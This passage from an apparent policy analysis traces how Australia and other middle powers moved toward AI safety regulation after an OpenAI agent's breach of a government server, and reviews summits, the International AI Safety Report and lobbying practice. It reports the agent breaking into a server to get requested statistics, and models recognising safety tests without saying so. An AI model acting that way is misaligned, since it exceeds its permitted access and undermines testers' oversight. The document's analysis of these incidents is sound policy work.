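Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations on 24 September that the breach was unacceptable. The same day, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the terms of reference for a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties for AI companies and whether current offences and penalties were sufficient, so the government was already considering regulation before the review had gathered any evidence. The AI Safety Institute was one of four bodies that worked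 with PM&C on the review.

The review produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November Albanese accepted them all and announced an AI safety regulator.

### From data centres to frontier models

Australia was already planning a different kind of AI law when the agent's break-in came to light. In a speech on 15 July 2026, Albanese had promised national rules for large data centres, mainly on power and water, and a new Office of AI to coordinate policy, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) explains. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) lists the concerns behind the framework as copyright, education, the workforce and energy.

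Six weeks later Albanese and the state and territory leaders discussed the plan. Their statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), set early 2027 as the date for legislation. It promised in general terms to "keep Australians safe", but its specific rules covered energy, water, land and training, and it contained no duties for the companies that build frontier models.

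By November the planned law covered those companies too. Developers would have to build security into every stage of making a model and manage serious risks. They would also have to alert the government quickly when something went wrong, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to comply, and the AI Safety Institute would assess the models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The standards would apply to every frontier company that wanted to operate in Australia (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

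That condition gives a middle power a way to regulate models built elsewhere. OpenAI's agent was an internal system that no Australian had bought or used, so it might have fallen outside a rule about products on the Australian market, and outside the 2024 guardrails.

Ministers also went further than the government's reviewers, promising measures that the reviewers had presented as options. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. It did argue that, because the market rewards companies for building capable systems quickly, regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety.

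A parliamentary committee pushed in the same direction. The committee, which was set up in August to study AI and had members from both main parties, wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings, and security agencies to get early access to any new model trained in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

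It is hard to know how independent this advice was. The government was accused of vetting the letter, and a senator then raised concerns about political interference (The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted*, 2026). If ministers did shape the letter, it shows what they were prepared to accept and is weaker evidence that the committee changed their minds. The committee's final report, with more than 40 recommendations, also covered a safety regulator (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*), but Albanese had announced a regulator two weeks before the report came out.

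### Which ideas came from the advocates

The table compares the main measures of November 2026 with what advocates and officials had proposed before anyone in government knew of the breach.

| Measure | Earlier proposal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment of models by the institute | Good Ancestors asked for an institute with its own technical staff; the 2024 guardrails included testing | Britain's institute was already testing models |
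| Binding safety duties for developers | The March 2025 letter; the 2024 guardrails | The EU had such duties, and Labor was already drafting an AI law |
| A regulator with large fines | Implied by the letter's call for an AI Act | Australia already had an online safety regulator with similar powers |
| Quick reports of serious incidents | Not a main demand of the budget submission or the letter | OpenAI's delay; talks between governments on common reporting standards |
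| An offence of failing to prevent harm by a model | Not a main demand of either document | Australian law already had an offence of this type for foreign bribery |
| Staff exchanges with AI companies, and more of their research in Australia | Not a main demand of either document | Labor was trying to attract AI investment |

The overlap is greatest for testing and binding duties, but officials in September 2026 could have drawn on the government's own 2024 proposal for these rather than a submission from Good Ancestors. The advocates had kept asking for the guardrails after ministers lost interest, which may have kept the idea respectable but does not show that they supplied the text.

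The measures that respond most directly to the incident have the least connection to the advocates' main demands. A company had taken months to report a breach, so ministers wanted a reporting duty. It was hard to say who was criminally responsible for what the agent did, so the reviewers suggested a new offence. It would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

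The suggested offence also exposes a weakness in the government's earlier reliance on existing laws, because computer crime laws generally assume that a person meant to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The Productivity Commission had wanted officials to look for gaps in the law before writing new rules, and the incident with OpenAI's agent seems to have revealed one.

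### What changed the government's mind

The incident best explains the timing. In April 2026 ministers were still relying on existing laws. In August they were planning rules for data centres, and by November they were promising a regulator for frontier AI. The same party and prime minister were in office throughout, so neither an election nor a change of leader caused the shift.

News of AI agents misbehaving abroad was not enough to change Australia's course. The Hugging Face hack and the British institute's report of nineteen incidents both came in July, but the Australian leaders' statement at the end of August still dealt with data centres. The September news seems to have mattered more because it involved an Australian government website and the name of Medicare, one of the country's most prized institutions. Advocates elsewhere should therefore be careful about expecting a foreign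 incident to create an opportunity for policy change at home.

Albanese may also have needed less persuading than other leaders. His government had already banned social media accounts for children under 16, so it had experience of imposing rules on American technology companies. It was going to legislate on AI anyway, and adding a safety chapter to a planned law takes much less effort than starting a new one. Without the data centre plan, the opportunity might have passed before anyone had drafted a bill.

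Public opinion probably made the decision easier without causing it. In a Lowy Institute poll in June 2026, before the breach became public, 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Good Ancestors had cited a figure of 69 per cent in January 2025, from a different question, and called it the highest in the world. Concern was already high when the government dropped the guardrails, so it cannot explain why ministers later embraced binding rules. It does mean ministers had little reason to fear a public backlash against regulation.

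OpenAI did not oppose the reporting duty. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. It had little choice after three months of silence, and a reporting duty is much cheaper for a developer than independent testing or criminal liability.

The institute's role is harder to assess. It helped with the review, and the reviewers wanted it to work more closely with the cyber agencies. The government then gave it the job of assessing models. Without the institute, ministers would have had to create a tester as well as a regulator, or leave testing to private firms. If the advocates' 2025 campaign did help create the institute, that was probably their most important contribution to the events of 2026, although they could not have planned it.

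But the institute did not raise the alarm. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) shows that the institute's first publication, a report on AI agents commissioned from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, came out in August, a month before the breach became known. The subject was well chosen, but the report was about interactions between agents from different organisations. The institute learned of the Medicare incident only after Services Australia had spent days checking it as an ordinary vulnerability. PM&C found that officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but were unsure whether this incident was new, so nobody considered early on what it meant for AI policy. The documents the government has released do not show what the institute's staff contributed to the review, or whether they proposed the institute's larger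 role.

Without the safety advocates or the incident, Australia would most likely still have passed an AI law in 2027, but it would have been mainly about data centres. With the incident but no advocates, it would probably still have introduced a reporting duty, since the reason for one was obvious. The advocates' biggest effect, if they had one, was on independent testing, which required an institution that already existed and an idea that officials had heard before.

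### A minor breach and broad powers

Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as "minor", and had said in September that it was not "malicious" and that there was no evidence of harm. A sceptic can reasonably ask why some stolen health statistics should lead to a new regulator, large fines and possibly a new crime. The suggested offence is especially broad because its scope depends almost entirely on what a court would consider "reasonable steps" to prevent harm by a model whose behaviour its own developers cannot fully predict. Governments also tend to keep powers they acquire after a scare.

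Some of the failures were the government's own. Its website let an agent in without a password, its staff missed OpenAI's email for a day and a half, and its agencies took more than a week to tell the prime minister's office. A regulator of AI companies would not fix these problems. Marles nevertheless said the review had found Australia's cyber protections "really good".

The reviewers answered that the incident mattered less for its immediate damage than for what it revealed about how prepared Australia was. This is the usual argument for investigating near misses in aviation. Burke added that action was urgent because, by his account, AI has cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The near-miss argument is convincing for duties to report incidents and submit to tests, which mostly produce information. It is weaker for criminal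 penalties, because the company's agent did little damage and nobody has established that OpenAI ignored a known danger.

Even the reporting duty would have helped less than ministers implied. OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have cut at most the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. To shorten the rest of the delay, the law would have to make developers monitor their agents while they run. The drafters could include this in the planned duty to manage serious risks.

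Experts who commented after the breach called for more than a deadline. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that tests should examine the methods an agent uses as well as whether it completes its task. This may be relevant here because an agent that retrieves the right statistics by breaking into a server would pass a test that checked only its answer. Others wanted more money and staff for the institute. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents.

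The government has promised a regulator, but parliament must first pass a bill that is due in 2027. The government has already backed away from one proposal for binding AI rules after hearing about the cost to business. Companies and economists will have several months to repeat that argument while the memory of the Medicare breach fades.

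## International reports, summits and networks as a way into domestic policy

Good Ancestors built part of its Australian campaign on a declaration that ministers had signed at a summit in Seoul. Advocates in any country whose government has made a promise abroad can do the same, because the promise has to be carried out at home. International meetings also produce evidence that officials can cite without seeming to take a campaigner's side, and they show hesitant ministries what their peers have already built.

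Coverage of Australia's AI Safety Institute links it both to other countries' example and to Australia's international commitments. ACS's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* presented it as following the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. One of the institute's tasks is to support Australia's commitments under international AI safety agreements, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*.

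Summits put the most pressure on the host government, which needs something to announce. Rishi Sunak unveiled Britain's AI Safety Institute in a speech previewing the Bletchley summit, a week before it began. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted that day that neither the summit nor the institute would deliver an international regulatory framework. Neither did, though Britain still has the institute.

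It is hard to tell how much difference these processes make, since a government may sign a promise that it already meant to keep.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government commissions the resulting International AI Safety Report, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition worked at the AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila in Montréal. Yoshua Bengio, as chair, is ultimately responsible for the report.

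More than 30 people wrote the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept, so governments could not veto sentences they objected to. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line.

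Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated panel members. China took part, but the United States, which had nominated an official for the first edition, was missing from the second.

The contributors disagree about AI. Some work for organisations concerned with severe risks, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt many of the more dramatic forecasts, also contributed, and Leicht was an informal reviewer. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Good Ancestors and The Future Society also reviewed it, so some of the groups lobbying governments had commented on the evidence they would later cite.

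Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, yet leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture. The team sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

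The team's judgement on loss of control was more cautious than ControlAI's. Current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but they were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to detect when they were being tested, so tests before release might miss dangerous abilities. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but most such measures remained voluntary.

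The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The report makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps keep 29 governments involved, but it also means an advocate who wants a law has to supply the argument for it.

The evidence in the 2026 edition dates from before December 2025. By July, when the British institute disclosed its nineteen incidents, an official relying on the report would have had an outdated picture of how agents behave. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the team limited the second to risks that arise at the frontier. The narrower scope suits safety-focused actors but gives campaigners against discrimination less to use.

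Governments have mostly used the report to support things they were already doing. In a UK government press release on the first edition, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would give decision-makers the evidence they needed "to seize the opportunities of AI". A ministerial statement on the newly renamed AI Security Institute, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025), cited the report's warnings about future risks, but ministers had already changed the name. Australia's industry ministry has a page about each edition. *International AI safety report 2026* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and lists the charity Good Ancestors among the Australian contributors. Being credited by the ministry it lobbies gives the charity some standing. None of these examples shows that the report changed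 an official's decision.

### The report in Ottawa

On 16 June 2026, people from several AI policy organisations with links to government met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes the event, which was held under a rule that comments could be reported but not attributed. Bengio, who spoke by video and on the record, argued that Canada could gain a lot from AI but also lose a lot if others used it unsafely or to dominate the country economically.

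The discussion soon moved from the science to what Canada could do. One policy adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser thought Canada lacked the leverage and would need a coalition of middle powers to get it. Another participant, who had recently been to California, said many people working on frontier models did not trust the American government to act in good faith, so they wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate".

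The meeting came too late to affect Canada's AI strategy, which the government had published twelve days earlier. Carney was at the G7 summit in France that week, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition under American leadership. He reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, which was nearly the opposite of what the advisers in Ottawa wanted. The idea of middle powers working together was not new either. Carney had called for it in a speech at Davos in January, and Ramadori had recommended a coalition to the strategy task force. The event gave people who already worked on AI policy a reason to meet and exchange views. That may matter later, but there is no evidence that the meeting changed a Canadian decision.

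### What Singapore got from a list of research topics

Singapore's government took advantage of a large machine-learning conference that brought thousands of researchers to the city in April 2025. It invited about a hundred scientists and officials from eleven countries to a separate meeting on AI safety. The planning committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The organisers started from the first International AI Safety Report, collected comments on a draft and published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in May.

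The Consensus divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. It implicitly calls on governments to fund research but requests nothing else from them, which made agreement easier. Rival companies and countries can work together on measuring a danger even if they disagree about who should be allowed to create it, much as competing airlines share information about crashes.

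Singapore gained diplomatic standing. Two months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, Singapore had Chinese professors and staff from American AI companies working together on the Singapore Consensus. This is valuable to a small state that trades with both superpowers, whether or not anyone does the research. The domestic effect is harder to find. Singapore already had its safety institute, and the Consensus did not lead to any binding rule there. The scientists gained a government's backing for research on controlling very capable systems, and they could cite that backing to funders elsewhere.

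### How safety lost its place at the summits and got it back

| Meeting | What came out of it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on frontier risks from 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Any duty on companies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Support for safety institutes from ten countries and the EU; safety commitments from 16 companies | China's signature on the leaders' declaration |
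| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | American and British signatures |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration, mainly on sharing the benefits of AI | Much on frontier risks |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Promises on testing, shutdown and incident reports from nine governments and about ten companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

AI safety lost its place on the agenda at the 2025 Paris summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment for France and called the meeting an "action" summit. The new American vice-president, JD Vance, told the other leaders that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the meeting was about signalling a commitment to accelerate AI, and that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. The British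 government had presented the first International AI Safety Report as preparation for this summit, but an agreed evidence base evidently can't keep a subject on the agenda when the host and the most powerful guest want to discuss something else.

India, the next host, had different priorities again. In a foreword to the 2026 report, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Safety groups held events outside the official programme. In December 2025, The Future Society brought 140 leaders and experts to London with the OECD and UNESCO, opening with a reception at the House of Lords (The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026)). In New Delhi, AI Safety Connect gathered senior policymakers and safety advocates for a discussion (Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI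 Safety Coordination*).

Macron was also the host when safety returned to the summit agenda. On 9 November 2026 he gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, and secured the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France still had the same president, so the summer's incidents with AI agents and the American export controls more likely explain the shift. The UN Security Council had also met on AI in September. Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

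Safety advocates were more closely involved this time. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect as signatories alongside the companies. Their signatures show that they had access and supported the result, but not that they wrote any of it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak.

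The wording supports CeSIA. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which addresses the kind of incident that had alarmed governments. But they agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and qualified this again with "as appropriate" later in the same sentence. The governments agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Neither group set any dates. The text also differs between versions, as "verification" appears among the urgent priorities in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Canadian version.

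Two passages could still be useful in domestic policy. Governments promised secure channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation, and an advocate in Ottawa or Oslo can check whether such a channel exists. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This commitment has little effect in a country without such standards, so advocates there have a reason to ask for them.

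The first published list had six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain a day later. Germany was on neither list, although the British technology secretary had named it, France and Canada as partners on AI security in April (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

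### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government testers, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia joined as a founding member a year before it announced its own institute, and membership gave its officials a standing reason to raise the question of creating one.

Startup Daily still used the network's old name when it reported Australia's announcement in November 2025. In December, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, and a technical title made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The new name also omits "Institutes", which suits members such as France that never set up a separate institute.

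The network's members mainly compare test methods, which they can do under any name. Ayres and Charlton, the Australian ministers, list support for the network as part of an agreement between the Australian and British institutes. The signatories of the Paris Call want the network to help make evaluation results comparable and accessible to countries in different regions. But a ministry deciding whether to fund a safety institute can no longer cite an international network of safety institutes.

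### From the Seoul summit to a Korean law

South Korea looks like the best example of a summit promise that became an institution and then a law. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who co-hosted the Seoul summit, said that Korea would set up a safety institute, and it opened in November 2024. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December, twelve days after it impeached Yoon for declaring martial law. The Act provides for the institute and requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks and to monitor for safety incidents.

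The Seoul summit explains Korea's AI safety institute better than it explains the country's AI law. A parliamentary subcommittee had approved an earlier AI bill in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. That bill was mainly meant to promote the industry, and it expired when the assembly's term ended in May 2024. Legislators then merged 19 new bills into the Act. Korea would very probably have passed an AI law without the summits, but they may be the reason the Act includes a safety institute and duties for the largest models. These ideas were prominent in Seoul in 2024 and much less so when work on the first bill began.

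The Korean experts who mattered most worked on human rights, information security and AI ethics rather than catastrophic risk. Human rights groups and the National Human Rights Commission were mainly concerned with discrimination, surveillance and redress for people harmed by AI. They criticised the early bill's principle of permitting new technology first and regulating it afterwards, and the final Act left the principle out. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's first director, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University who had worked on AI ethics guidelines for years. Like Hogarth in Britain, he could decide much of what a new body did, but the president had promised to create it before Kim became its director.

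### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit in December 2026. Burnham will host the other leaders in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). Burnham hopes they will agree to what the Prime Minister's Office calls a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In September he had already offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

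The details are still vague. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 27 November that the government would publish its priorities after Miami. He said the aim was to deal with the most critical risks in order to "drive adoption and enable growth", so the compact may have to serve several purposes.

The G20 has one clear advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China both belong to it. Turobov and colleagues (2025) found no language of racing or rivalry in the passages on AI governance in 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. This is mildly encouraging, though diplomats rarely put their rivalries into a joint text. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder* recounts that the United States boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit over the hosts' framing of climate and development, and that the other members adopted a declaration anyway. Members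 could also adopt an AI compact without the United States, but it would then leave out the government with the most power over frontier developers.

Krasodomski (2026) similarly argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain has little to offer either country in return except its testers' skills and its position as host.

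The presidency also has a drawback for advocates in Britain. The government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This approach could delay the binding rules Labour promised in 2024 until at least the end of 2027. An international process can therefore give a government a reason to delay legislation, as well as commitments to meet. South Korea legislated without waiting for a global deal, and Australia plans to do the same.

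### Does coordination need a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and two Chatham House colleagues, argues that better summits and clearer principles cannot resolve the conflict of interests at the frontier. International bodies cannot enforce anything. The United States has no incentive to accept treaty limits on its companies when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Middle powers are reluctant to press for strict rules because they worry about losing access to frontier technology.

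Poorer countries have even less reason to make frontier safety a priority, because many of them mainly want computing power, data and infrastructure. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members to the Safety Report's panel, and Sierra Leone was the only African signatory among the Paris Call's first nine governments. Richer middle powers have also found American offers more attractive. According to Brookings, Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU.

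Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great to accept. They note that the Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. They also cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis may not produce good cooperation.

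The months after the paper came out provided a small test of its argument. The incidents of 2026 were far less serious than Chernobyl, yet the Paris Call, Burnham's initiative and Australia's promise of a regulator followed. National governments moved further than international bodies, which fits the paper's account of the deadlock. But the argument is hard to disprove, because if a shock produces only a declaration, the argument's supporters can always say that the shock was too small.

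Their more useful advice is that governments should prepare draft treaties with red lines already agreed, technical means of shutting models down, and private channels between experts in rival countries. They also want safety institutes to have formal powers and funding to respond in a crisis, instead of only advising. Advocates can ask their own governments for this last measure without waiting for the United States or China. With such powers and funding, Australia's institute might have heard about the Medicare breach sooner.

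## Skills, staff and money

Governments will want draft treaties and emergency powers in a crisis, so someone has to pay people to write them beforehand. Few people have all the skills for this. A good machine-learning researcher may never have read a budget bid, and an experienced lobbyist may misunderstand a test result.

### What each route demands

Members of an advisory body need to write recommendations that keep their meaning when summarized. Shelly Bruce's proposed reporting duty in Canada might have fared better as a single sentence specifying who must report what, to whom and by when. Testers in a safety institute have to explain their results to ministers. Campaigners in a parliament need to be good at conversation, and then at drafting amendments that fit a bill already under way. A budget submission needs a credible cost estimate, and summit diplomacy requires knowing which ministry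 at home will have to keep any promise made there.

Researchers and advocates all need to know the timetable for budgets and legislation. A digital ministry can do little about funding once the finance ministry has stopped taking bids, and a member of the Commons cannot amend a bill that has moved to the Lords. Companies have the money to follow these timetables closely and meet the people who decide. lgonza and a co-author found that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers in Britain's science department had 37 recorded meetings about AI with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, compared with 28 with all non-industry groups combined.

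### What 140 briefings taught one adviser

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, gives an unusually detailed account of this work. García Martínez leads ControlAI's contacts with British parliamentarians and held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent and members of the devolved legislatures 22 per cent.

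By her account, the first ten or so supporters came slowly, because the pitch was still rough and nobody wanted to be first. Numbers then rose steadily with each briefing until the campaign had 40 or 50. After that, growth sped up as supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

Growth may have sped up in the last phase, but the published totals don't show the runaway growth that her account suggests. From February to early May 2026, the campaign gained at most about eleven supporters a month, compared with an average of about eight since it began.

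This is also a practitioner's own account, with no comparison group of similar politicians who got no briefing or a different one. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI also made politicians more receptive. In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported the campaign. A year later, the campaign's rate was close to half. Better briefings could explain the rise, but so could the example of colleagues or a year of alarming news.

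Her practical advice is more useful than her growth curve. MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents, and some peers have none. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. They were unlikely to read a technical paper, but many welcomed 45 minutes to ask basic questions.

She replaces jargon with lines a politician can repeat to a constituent, such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. She also looks for the belief behind an objection. For example, one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system with unacceptable risks. She suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm.

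She advises giving every party the same message, because people who hear different versions will eventually compare them. She also recommends saying how certain a claim is and admitting when a question falls outside one's expertise. ControlAI's own method is somewhat in tension with giving everyone the same message. Its statement asks for binding regulation, but she writes that conversations focused more directly on a ban as politicians came to understand the issue. A politician who signed the statement and only later heard about the ban could feel misled. An adviser can avoid this by mentioning the ban in the first meeting.

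A parliamentarian once interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She learned from this to discuss next steps early. One politician can't stop superintelligence, but can ask a minister a question or sponsor an amendment.

On concessions, she advises deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are essential. Someone who thinks that either a carbon tax or tradable permits would work can let the other side choose. In the kill switch amendment, the power to order a shutdown was essential, but the minister's deadline for reporting to Parliament could have been longer.

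Before the campaign began, staffers and MPs told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians did. She concludes that campaigners shouldn't give up a core message because a few people dislike it. Her conclusion is reasonable, though campaigners who ignored the same warning and failed are less likely to publish their lessons.

Much of the remaining work is maintaining relationships. She follows up repeatedly when people don't reply, asks at the end of a meeting whether a colleague might be interested, and accepts offers of coffee even when time is short. A colleague pointed out that someone who rushes through their talking points and leaves looks like a salesperson.

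### One finding, two ministries

Explaining technical findings to politicians takes skill, because memorable wording can mislead. *AI Safety Briefing*, a sheet for volunteers who meet politicians, reports that one of Anthropic's models recognised that it was being tested in 29 per cent of safety audits without saying so. It credits the figure to the company's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. The entry's heading, "Thinking one thing, saying another", is memorable, but a hurried reader could conclude from it that the model deceived its testers in 29 per cent of cases. The figure measures only how often the model recognised the test without saying so, and a model can do that and still behave as it would elsewhere.

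A careful brief for any ministry could start with the same three points. AI companies test new models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. In 29 per cent of the safety audits of one 2026 model, the model recognised that it was being tested and did not say so. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, and nobody knows how often this happens.

The rest of the page depends on what the ministry controls. The table sketches two briefs for an imaginary country with no testing team, and the budget request is invented.

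| Part of the page | Finance ministry | Security ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision sought | Fund a government testing team at 8 million euros a year for four years, with a review after two | Keep AI agents out of sensitive networks until government testers have tried them in conditions that resemble ordinary work |
| Why it matters here | Ministries are buying AI on the strength of suppliers' tests, and taxpayers will pay if those tests are too flattering | An agent that passed a test it recognised could still misuse its access to a live network, and a hostile supplier could train one to do so |
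| Cost | Mostly salaries and computing time; Britain has set aside 240 million pounds over four years, Australia 29.9 million dollars in total | Testers' time, a copy of the network to test on, and a delay for each new system |
| Likely objection | Suppliers and the British institute already test models, but they don't test the systems as ministries here have set them up | No test looks exactly like real work, so the ministry should also limit what each agent can reach and record what it does |
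| What nobody knows | How much misleading test results have cost governments | Whether the audited model would have behaved worse outside a test |
| Next step | The official for digital spending requests a full bid before the budget deadline | The head of network security adds the test to the approval checklist |

The finance official's page gives a price, a comparison and a point at which to stop paying, while the security official's page proposes a rule that may need no new money or law. Leaving extinction out of both pages is legitimate as long as the sender doesn't deny caring about it if asked. A good check is whether each official could read the other's page without finding a contradiction.

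### How people get in

Some people start with a research fellowship. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* surveyed the projects on offer at four programmes in December 2026: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. These programmes mainly train researchers, so graduates may know a lot about AI models but little about how ministries work. Places and jobs are also hard to get. Garg had spent several months applying for short-term research posts in AI safety, mostly without success.

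Think tanks can bring researchers closer to government. In guidance for applicants to one of its fellowships, Chatham House (2024) suggested studying how countries with different resources, including middle powers, could realistically develop sovereign AI. A fellow who spends a year on that question would meet officials working on it.

Other programmes place people directly in government. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that an organisation backed by the donor Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in US congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows were involved in negotiations on AI legislation. A middle power that copied this model with American money would also face questions about why foreigners were paying its parliament's advisers.

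A secondment, in which someone works for the government while keeping a job elsewhere, raises similar concerns. Before the Bletchley summit, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, arranged to spend a day a week advising the science department. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, had reservations about such arrangements because people with close ties to the bodies they want to regulate can't expect others to see them as objective. But a department with nobody who understands frontier models has few other ways to get that expertise quickly.

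Short courses are the easiest way into the field. BlueDot Impact teaches AI governance to policy professionals, and by 2023 it listed the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among its alumni's employers, along with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Torchbearer Community trains volunteers in ControlAI's methods.

There is little good evidence on whether any of this works. A list of alumni's employers doesn't show that a programme made a difference, because selective programmes choose people who would probably have found good jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare how many fellows and how many narrowly rejected applicants worked in government a few years later. García Martínez's route suggests that technical training isn't essential. She is an economist with a master's degree in philosophy and public policy, although some of her colleagues have done technical research.

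### Research or advocacy

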